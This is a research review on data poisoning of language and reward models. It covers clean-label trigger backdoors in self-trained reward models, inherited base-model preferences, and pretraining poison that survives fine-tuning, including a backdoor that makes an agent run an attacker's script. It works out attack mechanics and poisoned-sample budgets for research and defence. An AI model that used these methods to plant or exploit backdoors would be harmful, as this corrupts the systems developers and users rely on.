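A search of the research literature found no experiment that poisons only the unlabeled data of a self-trained reward model, or of a language model that judges answers and learns from its own judgments. The predictions here instead come from comparing how reward models and image classifiers label their data. A backdoor attack would probably still work, because the model only has to label the planted examples correctly and learn the trigger they share. A targeted attack, in which a wrong label spreads along a chain of similar examples, probably wouldn't work without major changes.

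### The closest experiment

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, poisoned reward models that score the output of image generators. Their attacker submits pairs of pictures but doesn't label them. Each pair contains a slightly altered good picture and a visibly worse one, so an honest annotator should choose the altered picture. The alteration is too faint for most people to notice, but it changes what the reward model's image encoder detects. A bowl of mixed fruit might register as strawberries, for example, and the reward model would learn to prefer strawberries whenever a prompt mentions fruit.

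The attack had six goals of this kind. With 2% of the pairs poisoned, two reward models gave the higher score to the picture with the attacker's chosen feature in 88% to 100% of test pairs, up from 8% to 56% before the attack. In a separate check on 120 pairs, annotators chose the altered picture 92% of the time. So an attacker can corrupt a reward model without writing any labels, at least when people do the labeling and the attacker knows which encoder the reward model uses.

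Self-labeling might defeat this attack, which works because people and the encoder respond to different things in the same picture. When a reward model labels its own pairs, only the encoder's response determines the labels. One of the six goals was to make reward models prefer blood in pictures of traffic accidents. Unpoisoned reward models chose the bloody picture only 8% to 26% of the time, so they would probably have marked many of the altered pictures as losers, and training on those labels would have made them choose blood even less often. Duan and colleagues note that when AI judges do the labeling, the attack requires the judge to prefer the altered picture, but they didn't test whether judges do. A trigger avoids this problem if the reward model has no initial preference for or against it.

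### How self-trained reward models differ from image classifiers

The table compares the image experiments with Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling and shows which side each difference probably helps.

| Difference | Chain (targeted attack) | Trigger (backdoor) |
|---|---|---|
| Three labeling rounds instead of continual relabeling | Developer | Neither |
| No heavily distorted copies of the data | Developer | Attacker |
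| Tens of thousands of labels instead of 40 | Developer, slightly | Attacker, slightly |
| Labels that compare two answers | Unclear | Attacker |
| Text instead of pictures | Developer | Developer, slightly |
| A pretrained starting point | Depends on the model | Attacker |
| Answers written by the developer's own model | Developer | Developer |

### Three rounds of labeling

FixMatch relabels its data at every training step, so a wrong label can spread along Carlini's chain a little at a time. He et al. labeled their pool only three times, so a wrong label would have to spread just as far in three rounds, and the reward model would need at least 80% confidence in it each time.

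A trigger doesn't need repeated labeling to work. Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested their trigger in ordinary supervised training on CIFAR-10, where the labels never change, and it worked on 99.8% of test images. One round of correct pseudo-labels might therefore be enough to implant a trigger.

Some reward models, such as the one Liang and colleagues built, update their pseudo-labels throughout training, which brings them closer to FixMatch. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the danger in language models that label their own answers by majority vote. Once a popular wrong answer becomes the label, training makes that answer more common, and the next vote is more lopsided. Wrong majorities also become much more frequent as questions get harder. A chain would be more likely to succeed against a reward model that keeps updating its labels. The memory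 of earlier labels that Liang and colleagues added would slow the chain down, but it protects wrong labels as well as correct ones.

### No distorted copies

Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling changes only the order of the answers in a pair, whereas FixMatch uses heavily distorted copies of pictures to teach a classifier to treat similar pictures alike, which helps labels spread. Plain pseudo-labeling, which doesn't use distorted copies, is the method most similar to Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling, and it was one of the four older methods that Carlini's attack rarely fooled. Those methods were also much less accurate, though, so their resistance may have had other causes.

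Distortions also destroy triggers. In supervised training on CIFAR-10 with 5% of the examples poisoned, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that a small patch worked on 83.4% of test pictures without heavy distortions and on none with them. They had to spread their own trigger across the whole picture so that some of it would survive. A trigger phrase in an answer reaches the reward model intact, so a short phrase may be enough.

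### Tens of thousands of labels

Many of Carlini's attacks were on classifiers with only 40 labels, while reward models have started with far more. Llama3-8B got 43,750 labeled pairs in the study by He and colleagues, and *GRAM-R2* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) started from a million. But 43,750 is only about 6% of the 700,000 pairs that He and colleagues used. In Carlini's tests, labeling 8% of the pictures made two methods harder to poison but didn't protect FixMatch.

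For a targeted attack, the number of labels near the target probably matters more than the total. Preference data has to be spread across everything people ask about, so a set of 43,750 pairs might contain nothing about vacuum cleaners. The extra labels help the developer defend against a chain, but less than you would expect from their number.

Adding more annotations may help a trigger attack succeed, because the attack depends on correct pseudo-labels and a reward model trained on more annotations labels the planted pairs more reliably.

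### Labels that compare two answers

CIFAR-10 has ten classes, while a preference pair has two possible winners. When Carlini's attacker didn't know the labeled data, half of the attacks gave the target a wrong label other than the intended one. That can't happen with two labels, because the only wrong label is the intended one. But a label that changes at random is as likely to end up right as wrong, so it is unclear whether having only two labels helps the attacker.

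Comparisons make a backdoor easier to plant. To attach a trigger to the class "horse", an attacker needs pictures that the classifier labels as horses. For a reward model, the attacker needs answers that it scores higher than their alternatives, and anyone who writes both answers can arrange this by making the one without the trigger worse. The backdoor would also be broader, because the reward model would learn to associate the trigger with winning answers on any subject.

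Only the differences between two answers affect which one wins, so an attacker who uses a phrase needs it to appear in the better answer and not in the other.

### Text instead of pictures

Carlini's simplest chain blends photographs, but sentences can't be blended halfway. An attacker could write a series of answers that change gradually, but a small change in wording can abruptly change the meaning, or even reverse it, as adding "not" can. It is unknown whether a reward model's labels would spread along such a series.

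Text triggers, by contrast, are well established. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists triggers such as rare words, inserted sentences, and patterns of style or grammar. In most of this work, the attacker sets the labels. The review describes clean-label backdoors in text as harder and less explored, because the text must still make sense with the trigger in it. In a preference pair, an awkward trigger could also make the better answer look worse, and the reward model might then label it the loser.

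### A pretrained starting point

A reward model starts from a pretrained language model, so it can identify a clearly better answer early in training. This helps a trigger for the same reason extra labels do.

A wrong label can't spread far along a chain if the model starts out judging the target comparison confidently and correctly. But public starting weights can help an attacker build a shorter chain, as they did in Carlini's tests.

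How much an attacker learns from public weights depends on the model. Llama3-8B scored 52 on RewardBench before any preference training, barely better than guessing, so its weights reveal little about which answers the finished reward model will rank higher. PairRM was already a public reward model, so anyone could have run it on a pair beforehand to see which answer it would rank higher and with what confidence. It would probably have been the easiest to attack of the three models He and colleagues trained.

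### When the developer's model writes the answers

These attacks assume that an outsider can add complete pairs to the pool. That is plausible for the Stack Exchange posts that Wang and colleagues used, but developers often have their own language model write both answers. In the simplest procedure described in *West-of-N* (2024), the language model answers each unlabeled prompt twice and a preference model picks the winner, so an outsider could supply the prompts but not the answers.

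The attacker can't vote on which reply is better, and this probably protects the developer more than any other difference. If a prompt asks for a certain phrase, both replies will tend to contain it, so it won't affect the comparison. The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* relied on prompts that make a model roughly equally likely to give a normal answer or the attacker's answer, and the attacker's votes then decided which reply won. Without those votes, only one of the two replies would contain the attacker's text about half the time, but it would be the better reply about as often as the worse one, so the effects would cancel out. The attacker would instead need prompts that lead the model to include the phrase mainly in its better replies.

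Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tested how prompts alone affect a language model that labels its own answers by majority vote. They added requests designed to get around safety training to a set of math problems, then trained five models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The share of harmful answers fell in 13 of 15 tests, stayed the same in one, and rose in one, from 82% to 94%.

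In Khattar and colleagues' results, one model went from complying with 74% of a set of harmful requests to complying with none after this training. The voting rule helps explain the drop, as they point out. The vote compares only how the answers end, and refusals tend to end in the same words while harmful answers end in many different ways, so refusals can win even when they are in the minority. This is a better explanation than their conclusion that the training amplifies whatever a model already does, which doesn't fully explain the results.

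Prompts that combined a harmful request with a math problem made a model more harmful, even though the harmful requests alone had made the same model safer. An attacker can therefore influence self-labeling with prompts alone, but whether the model becomes more harmful or safer depends on details of the labeling rule that an outsider may not know. The experiments used language models rather than reward models, and the attacker added 60 harmful prompts for every 100 math problems, a far higher proportion than in the attacks on image classifiers.

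### How correct labels can teach a trigger

A made-up example shows how a reward model could learn a trigger from pairs that it labels correctly. Suppose one answer in a pair contains the trigger phrase and the other doesn't. The reward model gives the answer with the phrase this chance of winning:

$$P = \sigma(2g + v)$$

Here g is the quality gap, which is positive if the answer with the phrase is better and negative if it is worse. The reward model's weight on quality is 2. Its weight on the phrase, v, starts at 0, so the phrase initially has no effect on the reward.

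The attacker plants a pair in which the better answer contains the phrase and the gap is 0.7. The reward model gives that answer a probability of σ(1.4), or 0.80, which is just enough to pass the threshold of 0.8. The pseudo-label sets the target probability to 1, so training raises the 0.80 by increasing both the weight on quality and the weight on the phrase. The first increase in v is proportional to the shortfall, 1 − 0.80 = 0.20.

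An attacker who writes labels can push harder. In the reverse pair, the phrase is in the worse answer, which the reward model gives a 0.20 chance of winning. If the attacker marks that answer as the winner, the first push is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80, four times as large as with the correctly labeled pair. The disadvantage of an attacker who can't write labels grows during training, because a higher v makes the reward model more confident in the correct label and leaves less to learn from it. If the weight on quality stays at 2, raising v from 0 to 3 takes about ten times as many training steps with the correctly labeled pair as with the flipped one.

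If v does reach 3, the backdoor is strong. An answer that contains the phrase but is worse by a gap of 1 now has a 73% chance of winning, up from 12%.

At this point the backdoor can also make the reward model produce false labels, which the attacker couldn't write. Suppose the pool contains another pair, in which the phrase is in the worse answer and the gap is 0.5. In the first round, the reward model gives the better answer a 73% chance and sets the pair aside. Once v is 3, it gives the worse answer an 88% chance, so the pair enters the training set with the wrong winner.

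A real reward model has billions of weights, not two, and might ignore the phrase if quality alone explains the labels. Shejwalkar and colleagues saw signs of this in two CIFAR-10 classes that FixMatch recognized well. The attack succeeded only about 65% of the time on these classes, and the researchers suspect that the pictures were so easy that the model didn't need the trigger to classify them.

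### Would a higher threshold help?

The size of the first push follows from the confidence threshold. If the reward model gives the pseudo-label a probability p, the training penalty is −log p, and the push on the score difference is 1 − p. Every pair that passes a threshold s has p of at least s, so

$$\text{first push} = 1 - p \le 1 - s$$

No pair's first push can exceed 0.20 at a threshold of 0.8, or 0.05 at FixMatch's threshold of 0.95. A higher threshold weakens each poisoned pair, but it doesn't exclude pairs in which one answer is clearly better. In the example, the attacker would have to widen the gap from 0.7 to about 1.5. The limit also depends on hard labels, which treat the model's preferred answer as a certain winner. If the reward model trained on its own probability of 0.80 instead, the first push would be zero.

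The limit applies only if training continues from the model that assigned the labels. He et al. wrote their algorithm that way, but in their experiments they restarted each round from the original language model. A model that hasn't learned any preferences gives each answer about a 50% chance of being the better one, so the first push from every pair is about 0.5, whatever the threshold. The push from a planted pair then shrinks as the model learns to recognize quality. A wrong label from an earlier round has a stronger effect after a restart, because the restarted model learns from it as if a person had supplied it.

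### How many pairs would an attacker need?

Shejwalkar and colleagues created most of their backdoors by poisoning 0.2% of the training examples. The same share of the roughly 656,000 unlabeled pairs in He and colleagues' Llama3-8B experiment would be about 1,300 pairs. An attacker could write that many with little effort, so the main obstacle would be getting them into the pool.

The confidence threshold could increase the attacker's share of the training data. In the first round, about 51,000 unlabeled pairs passed, or 8% of the pool. If all 1,300 planted pairs had passed, they would have made up about 1.4% of that round's training set, seven times their share of the pool. By the third round, about 308,000 pairs passed, so the planted share would have fallen to about 0.4%. But if the planted pairs had passed only as often as the others, about 100 would have entered the first round. The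 attack depends heavily on how well the attacker can predict the reward model's confidence.

The looser filter that Wang and colleagues used kept about two thirds of the pairs in each round, so it could increase the attacker's share by at most half.

### An experiment that would settle the question

He and colleagues released their code, and their eight preference datasets are public, so a research group could test a backdoor directly. It would leave the labeled set untouched, add the same number of pairs to the unlabeled pool in each condition, and compare five versions:

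| Planted pairs | Who labels them | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| No trigger phrase | The reward model | Baseline |
| Phrase in the better or worse answer at random | The reward model | Shows whether seeing the phrase is enough to change scores |
| Phrase always in the better answer | The reward model | The attack itself |
| Phrase always in the better answer | The researchers, correctly | Shows how much self-labeling weakens the attack |
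| Phrase always in the worse answer | The researchers, with the winner reversed | Shows what control over labels would add |

In the main test, researchers would add the phrase to the worse answer in new pairs on unrelated subjects, and compare how often the reward model picks that answer with and without the phrase. After each round, they would also record how many planted pairs passed the threshold and which answers won. Poison rates from 0.1% to 1% of the unlabeled pairs would cover the range of the image experiments. Varying the threshold and comparing restarted with continued training would test the limit of 1 − s.

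This would take a modest amount of compute. Based on the training times that He and colleagues report, three rounds take roughly 35 hours on one GPU with Gemma-2B and about 140 with Llama3-8B. Running all five versions five times with Gemma-2B would take under 1,000 GPU-hours, plus the time to label the pool.

If the reward model picks the worse answer more often in the third version than in the second, the attack works through unlabeled data alone. The researchers should then repeat the test with a pool in which the developer's model writes every answer and the attacker supplies only prompts. A similar design could test the chain, a series of gradually changing answers that leads from a labeled pair to the target comparison.

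## Does a reward model inherit what its base model read?

Text planted on web pages could corrupt a reward model only if something the base model learned from it persists through preference training and changes the scores. Experiments on reward models that no one had tried to poison show that some traits of the base model persist, but how strongly depends on the trait and on the preference data.

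### Scoring every one-word answer

Whole answers differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which feature a reward model is rewarding. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with exhaustive token search. The researchers asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", gave the reward model every token in its vocabulary as an answer, and sorted the tokens by score. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 models and 256,000 for Gemma 2. Many are word fragments or pieces of code, but trying them all guarantees finding the highest-scoring one.

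They searched ten leading open reward models, six built on Llama 3 and four on Gemma 2. One developer had trained reward models on both bases with the same preference data. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". Across all ten, the choice of base model explained 27% of the variance in how differently the reward models ranked tokens.

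### Words of agency and words of communion

Christian and colleagues (2026) tested whether "Love" and "Freedom" were part of a wider pattern. They used a dictionary that psychologists had validated for measuring two broad kinds of value: agency, which is about individual goals ("success", "ability"), and communion, which is about relationships ("family", "friendship"). The same ten reward models scored 263 words from the dictionary as answers to 54 prompts, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

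When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. If the rankings follow a bell curve, the two groups overlap a great deal, and a randomly chosen result from a Llama-based model would place agency words higher than one from a Gemma-based model about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the base made no difference.

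The pattern reversed when the prompt asked for the worst thing, which suggests that the models differ in which values they reward and don't just score certain words higher whatever the prompt. A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less clear results. Gemma-based models ranked words about care higher as the best thing and lower as the worst, as expected. But the differences for authority, loyalty and sanctity were the same for both kinds of prompt, so they may only reflect how the models score those words in general.

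The difference also appeared among the highest-scoring answers, which matter most when a reward model is used to train a language model. On average, the Gemma-based models' top ten tokens included five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models' top ten included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the base model. Three of the four Gemma-based reward models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion. The developers also used different data and training methods.

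### The same difference in the base models

If the reward models inherited these preferences, the base models should show them too. Christian and colleagues gave the same 54 prompts to small Llama and Gemma language models and recorded the probability of each answer among 82 nouns that both vocabularies contain. Llama ranked agency words higher as the best thing, while Gemma ranked communion words higher. The difference appeared in both the instruction-tuned and the original pretrained versions, so it existed before any instruction tuning.

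They also looked for differences between the two base models without choosing the words in advance. The formula in the first section gives the language model that results from training on a given reward. It can also be solved for the reward that would turn one language model into another:

$$r_{1\to 2}(x, y) = c(x) + k \cdot \log\frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)}$$

Here π₁(y | x) and π₂(y | x) are the probabilities that the two models give answer y to prompt x, and k is a positive constant. The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it doesn't affect how the answers rank. This implicit reward is high for answers that the second model gives much more often than the first does.

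Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 2% of the time and Llama 20%. The ratio is 10, and its logarithm is 2.3. But a meaningless token with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a billion under Llama has a ratio of 1,000 and a logarithm of 6.9, so it would outrank "Freedom" even though neither model would ever say it. To prevent this, Christian and colleagues multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

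$$\text{score}(y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

where p is the first model's probability for the answer and q is the second's. "Freedom" now scores 0.25 and the meaningless token almost exactly zero. They checked the measure by training a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "tradition". When they compared the copy with the original, those ten words came out on top.

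They then compared Gemma with Llama on the "greatest thing ever" prompt, using all 85,517 tokens that the two vocabularies share. "Freedom" had the highest score, and "Love" had the second lowest, above only a formatting mark. They repeated the comparison for 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" every time. The gap generally grew with model size, so larger base models may pass on more of this trait. However, the comparison covers only one prompt and includes no reward models.

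### Same preference data, different base models

The strongest evidence for inheritance comes from reward models that Christian and colleagues trained themselves. They started from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and a Gemma model with 2 billion, and used the same preference pairs and settings for both. They saved a copy of each reward model every 1,000 training steps and ran the full token search on every copy.

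In the run with about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the first saved copy. The preference data narrowed it over the next few copies, as the Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words like "choice" and the Llama-based model raised its scores for communion words like "families". The gap did not narrow any further after about a third of the training.

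They then varied the data and added a third base model, Alibaba's Qwen. For comparison, they included two reward models that other researchers had trained with a regularizer, an extra term in the training penalty that keeps the model good at writing text while it learns to score.

| Base models compared | Preference pairs | Gap at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Still open |
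| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Mostly closed |
| Qwen and either of the others | 106,000 | Still open |
| Llama and Gemma, with the regularizer | More than 630,000 | Still large |

The choice between two preference datasets made little difference. Qwen favored communion even more than Gemma did, and its preference did not weaken during training. The regularizer may explain why the last gap stayed so large, because it is designed to preserve what the base model learned. But those two reward models also differ from the others in their training data, so the comparison can't show whether the regularizer is the cause.

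Christian and colleagues trained their reward models by low-rank adaptation, which leaves the base model's weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. Training all the weights might erase more of the inherited preference. One-word answers are also unlike what a reward model normally scores, although their 2025 study found similar patterns in longer sequences of tokens.

In the self-training experiment by He and colleagues, Llama3-8B had annotations for less than half the threshold of roughly 100,000 pairs. A model that has inherited a preference would probably repeat it in its pseudo-labels. If so, a large pool of unlabeled pairs wouldn't correct the preference, though the same number of annotated pairs might.

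### When preference data overrides the base model

Other evidence suggests that preference data can override what a reward model inherits. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained reward models from seven base models and gave each reward model two copies of the same answer that differed only in a short opening statement, such as "I am a woman." or "I am a man." An unbiased model would pick each copy half the time.

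Before preference training, each base model had its own preferences. Flan-T5-Large strongly preferred "white" to "hispanic", and Falcon-7B preferred the reverse. Kumar and colleagues then trained the models on Reddit comments, using upvotes as the preference labels. Afterwards, the models consistently favored "woman" among the gender statements and "black" among the racial ones, though they agreed less closely on race. One model trained on legal advice chose an answer with "I am a woman." over the same answer without it 98.8% of the time.

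The direction of the bias also depended on the dataset. Reward models trained on Anthropic's preference data, in which language models wrote the answers, favored answers with no statement. Kumar and colleagues conclude that these biases come mainly from the preference data.

Each Reddit dataset had about 10,000 pairs, far fewer than the 100,000 it took to bring the Llama- and Gemma-based models together on agency and communion, so the amount of data can't explain why one trait disappeared and the other persisted. The measurement may partly explain it. On the legal advice data, the seven reward models preferred one gender statement to another in 86% to 98% of comparisons on average. With the new bias so close to its maximum, any remaining influence of the base model would be hard to see.

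### A preference for the base model's own answers

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected answers to 977 prompts from eight language models and had reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu rank them. Tulu is a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama. Each group of reward models ranked the answers from its own base model or a close relative slightly higher than the other groups did, and this tendency persisted across different preference datasets. Because all the groups ranked the same answers, differences in quality can't explain it.

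The effect was small but statistically significant, and it remained when Malik and colleagues separated the reward models by preference data. The data also mattered, since reward models trained on preference pairs that included Tulu's answers favored Tulu more than those trained on other pairs.

Language models used as judges don't all behave this way. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges favored answers from their own model families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Even a slight preference could matter in self-training if the unlabeled pool mixes answers from several models, because the reward model would label answers from its own family as winners a little too often and then train on those labels.

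Malik and colleagues also found that a reward model inherits some of what its base model learned after pretraining. They took two versions of Llama 3.1 that share all their pretraining and trained a reward model from each on the same preference data. The reward model built on the raw pretrained version scored 64.9 on their benchmark, and the one built on Meta's instruction-tuned version scored 72.8.

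### Why some traits persist

The most likely explanation for these mixed results is that preference training mainly changes traits that the preference data covers. Each pair trains a reward model only on the difference between its two answers, so training has little overall effect on a feature that rarely differs within pairs, or that appears in the preferred answer as often as in the rejected one. Reddit commenters often say who they are, so the reward models in the first-person test may have had many examples to learn from. Few pairs in a typical dataset contrast an answer about freedom with an answer about love, so training would change the base model's preference between them slowly.

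Experiments on language models support this. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues trained models on survey questions that divide groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, and varied the share of answers from each side. On the questions covered in training, the models adopted the majority view in the data and exaggerated it. On other questions, they shifted in the same direction, but less.

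Liu and colleagues also tested whether a balanced dataset would remove a political preference that a model already had. Training the model to imitate the answers removed it. DPO left it almost unchanged. This makes sense because DPO scores an answer by how much more probable it has become since training began, so a preference that was there from the start doesn't count as an error. An ordinary reward model doesn't score answers relative to its starting point, so its inherited preferences should be easier to correct than this result suggests.

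Two further studies of language models found that the base model had lasting effects. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how models balance honesty against kindness, for example when a friend asks about a bad cake. The study combined two base models with two preference datasets and two training methods. The largest changes came in the first quarter of training, as in the experiment on agency and communion, and models trained from different bases still differed at the end. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025) swapped the instruction-tuning data of two models and tested them for 32 cognitive biases. Their patterns of bias depended more on pretraining than on the tuning data.

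This would make some of an attacker's goals much more realistic than others. Annotators compare thousands of polite and rude answers, so an inherited preference for rudeness would probably not last. But they may never compare two brands of vacuum cleaner, so an inherited preference for one brand could go uncorrected.

### From an inherited trait to a planted one

These studies show that a base model's traits can affect reward scores, but not that an attacker can choose which traits do. Nobody set out to make Llama favor freedom or Gemma favor love, and nobody knows which documents produced those preferences. The preferences might reflect millions of pages, and they might not come from the text alone, because Llama and Gemma also differ in design and training procedure. To isolate the text's effect, researchers would have to pretrain two copies of one model on data that differs in a single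 respect, then train a reward model from each.

An attacker would also have to produce the effect with a tiny share of the pretraining data, and the effect would have to survive instruction tuning. In Graf and colleagues' larger models, instruction tuning removed most of the effect of the planted text.

Developers commonly build the reward model and the language model from the same base, which might help the attacker. They have a reason to do so, because Malik and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked best when the two models came from the same lineage. A Tulu model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests reached about 60 with good Tulu-based reward models. With reward models built on Meta's instruction-tuned Llama, it reached only 54.5 to 56.4, even though those reward models had scored higher on the benchmark.

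If the reward model and the language model share a base model, a trait planted in that base could affect both the answers the language model writes and the scores they receive. Attacks that corrupt only the reward model often fail because the language model rarely writes the answer the attacker wants. A trait planted in the shared base could make the language model write that answer more often.

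## Does poisoned pretraining text survive later training?

Researchers have tested whether the influence of planted text outlasts later training in language models that write answers. Some backdoors with simple effects survived almost intact, while backdoors that unlock harmful answers mostly did not, and planted opinions faded to varying degrees. No published experiment seems to have built a reward model on a poisoned base model, so any conclusion about reward models is still an inference from these results.

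### Four attacks with different results

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) pretrained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. Each model had one of four planted behaviors. The researchers then tuned each model on clean data, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by DPO.

| Planted behavior | Needs a trigger? | Result after tuning |
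|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Up to 100% of answers were gibberish |
| Repeating the prompt, which can expose private instructions | Yes | Models above 1 billion parameters leaked more than clean models did under a hand-written attack |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in harmful answers |
| Preferring one brand over another, or a false fact over a true one | No | More comparisons favored the attacker's choice |

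The gibberish backdoor was the hardest to remove. It survived when only 0.001% of the tokens were poison, and at 0.01% it worked about as well as at 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues didn't try lower rates for the other three attacks. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the gibberish and prompt-repeating attacks in another model, but tested that model before any safety tuning, so its results don't show whether the attacks survive that tuning.

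The failure of the harmful-request backdoor is only partly reassuring, because the trigger still changed the poisoned models' behavior. When it was present, they often wrote incoherent text, which the safety classifier didn't count as harmful. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models, which received only 5% of a full training run, may not have been capable enough to give a coherent harmful answer.

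The brand attack is the most relevant to reward models. Zhang and colleagues gave a model a new question, such as whether HP or Epson printers use ink more efficiently, and compared the probabilities it assigned to two prewritten answers. They counted the attack as a success if the model assigned a higher probability to the answer favoring the attacker's brand. A reward model makes nearly the same kind of comparison. The attack also needs no trigger, so it could affect anyone who asks about those brands.

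This took a lot of poisoned text, however. The poison made up 0.1% of the corpus, or 100 million tokens, but it consisted of only 4,000 short dialogues (40 questions for each of 100 comparisons), so the models probably trained on each dialogue hundreds of times.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that larger corpora don't protect large models, because an attacker needs nearly the same number of poisoned documents at every size, not a fixed percentage of the corpus. They planted the gibberish backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, using 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. They trained 72 models in all.

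The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The 250 documents had a similar effect on the smallest model, where they made up 0.0035% of training tokens, and on the largest, where their share was 22 times smaller (0.00016%). The number of poisoned documents therefore mattered much more than their share. Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German.

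The earlier estimate that an attacker would need to try about 190,000 web pages relies on this result. But Souly and colleagues tested the gibberish models straight after pretraining, so 250 documents are enough to plant this backdoor but may not be enough for it to survive later training. Their documents also averaged 1,680 tokens, while the simulated web comments averaged 37.5 words, and nobody has shown that 250 comments of that length would work.

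### When later training removes a backdoor

Souly and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning removes the language-switching backdoor. They planted it in Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, by resuming its pretraining with poisoned text. Fine-tuning the model on 2,000 German questions with English answers then reduced the attack success rate almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, about 100 such examples reduced the rate to below 30%. But that backdoor came from poisoned fine-tuning data, so it may have been easier to remove than one planted during pretraining.

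In both tests, the tuning data taught the opposite of the planted behavior. A developer who didn't know about the backdoor would have such data only by luck. Ordinary data can also suppress a backdoor, but more slowly. In a Llama model with a backdoor planted during fine-tuning, about 100,000 harmless examples were needed to bring the backdoor's success rate close to zero.

Safety tuning data commonly counteracts an attack without being designed to. It pairs many harmful requests with refusals, and the harmful-request backdoor was the only backdoor that Zhang and colleagues could not make last. Sanderson and colleagues also saw clean preference training suppress such a backdoor. They argue that the training deactivates the backdoor without erasing it, because poisoned preference data can bring it back.

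These results mostly fit the explanation in the previous section, that later training mainly changes the behavior its data covers. But the gibberish backdoor survived training on chat data, even though that data is full of ordinary questions with sensible answers. The complexity of the behavior may also matter, since a model needs to retain much less to write gibberish than to write a coherent answer to a harmful request.

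### A backdoor that lasted through a full training pipeline

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether a more dangerous backdoor survives more stages of training. The backdoor was meant to make an agent issue a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, at a poisoning rate of 0.1%. They then trained each model on clean data to be an agent that runs commands on a computer, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

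The experiment used two triggers. One was a string of rare characters, which an attacker would have to place somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the word "anthropic", which could appear in a user's request without the attacker doing anything. The table shows how often each trigger worked after all the training, when the poison was plain prose. A prompt counts in the "any of 32" columns if at least one of 32 tries produced the command.

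| Parameters | File path, any of 32 | File path, per try | Rare string, any of 32 | Rare string, per try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

The figures are averages over three training runs, which sometimes differed widely. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model and the file-path trigger, the "any of 32" rate ranged from 24% to 84%. Results varied much less in the controls, where models without poison never produced the command and poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of tries when the prompt had no trigger.

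Counting a prompt as a success if any of 32 tries works makes sense for an attacker who gets many chances, but it makes the rare-string backdoor look stronger than it is. The backdoor's successes were also unevenly spread across prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each try, about 44% of prompts would have produced the command at least once. Only 10.5% did, and on those prompts the model gave the command about one time in six.

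DPO and reinforcement learning barely affected the file-path backdoor in the largest model. Its "any of 32" rate was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% at the end of training. Before fine-tuning, the rate averaged only 30.2%, because the base model hadn't yet been trained on the test's chat format. A developer who checked only the base model could therefore have greatly underestimated the backdoor.

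The trigger also generalized to file paths that were not in the poisoned text. The model responded to these about as often as to the original paths, so an attacker wouldn't need to predict the exact text a user will write.

### How much text did that take?

At a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents of roughly 200 tokens each. If only 0.13% of attempted web comments reach the training data, as Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try to post comments on nearly 400 million pages to plant that many. Zhang and colleagues consider 0.1% practical because an attacker might reach 0.27% of their corpus through Wikipedia alone. But Wikipedia made up 4.3% of that corpus, far more than its share of the newer Dolma 3.

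Smaller doses were much less effective. Hu and colleagues tested them in single runs, mostly with the rare string. In the 4-billion-parameter model, 50,000 documents produced the command on 0.8% of prompts and 2,500 documents on 1.4%, even with 32 tries per prompt. With 250 documents, the rate was zero in all five combinations of model size and trigger they tried.

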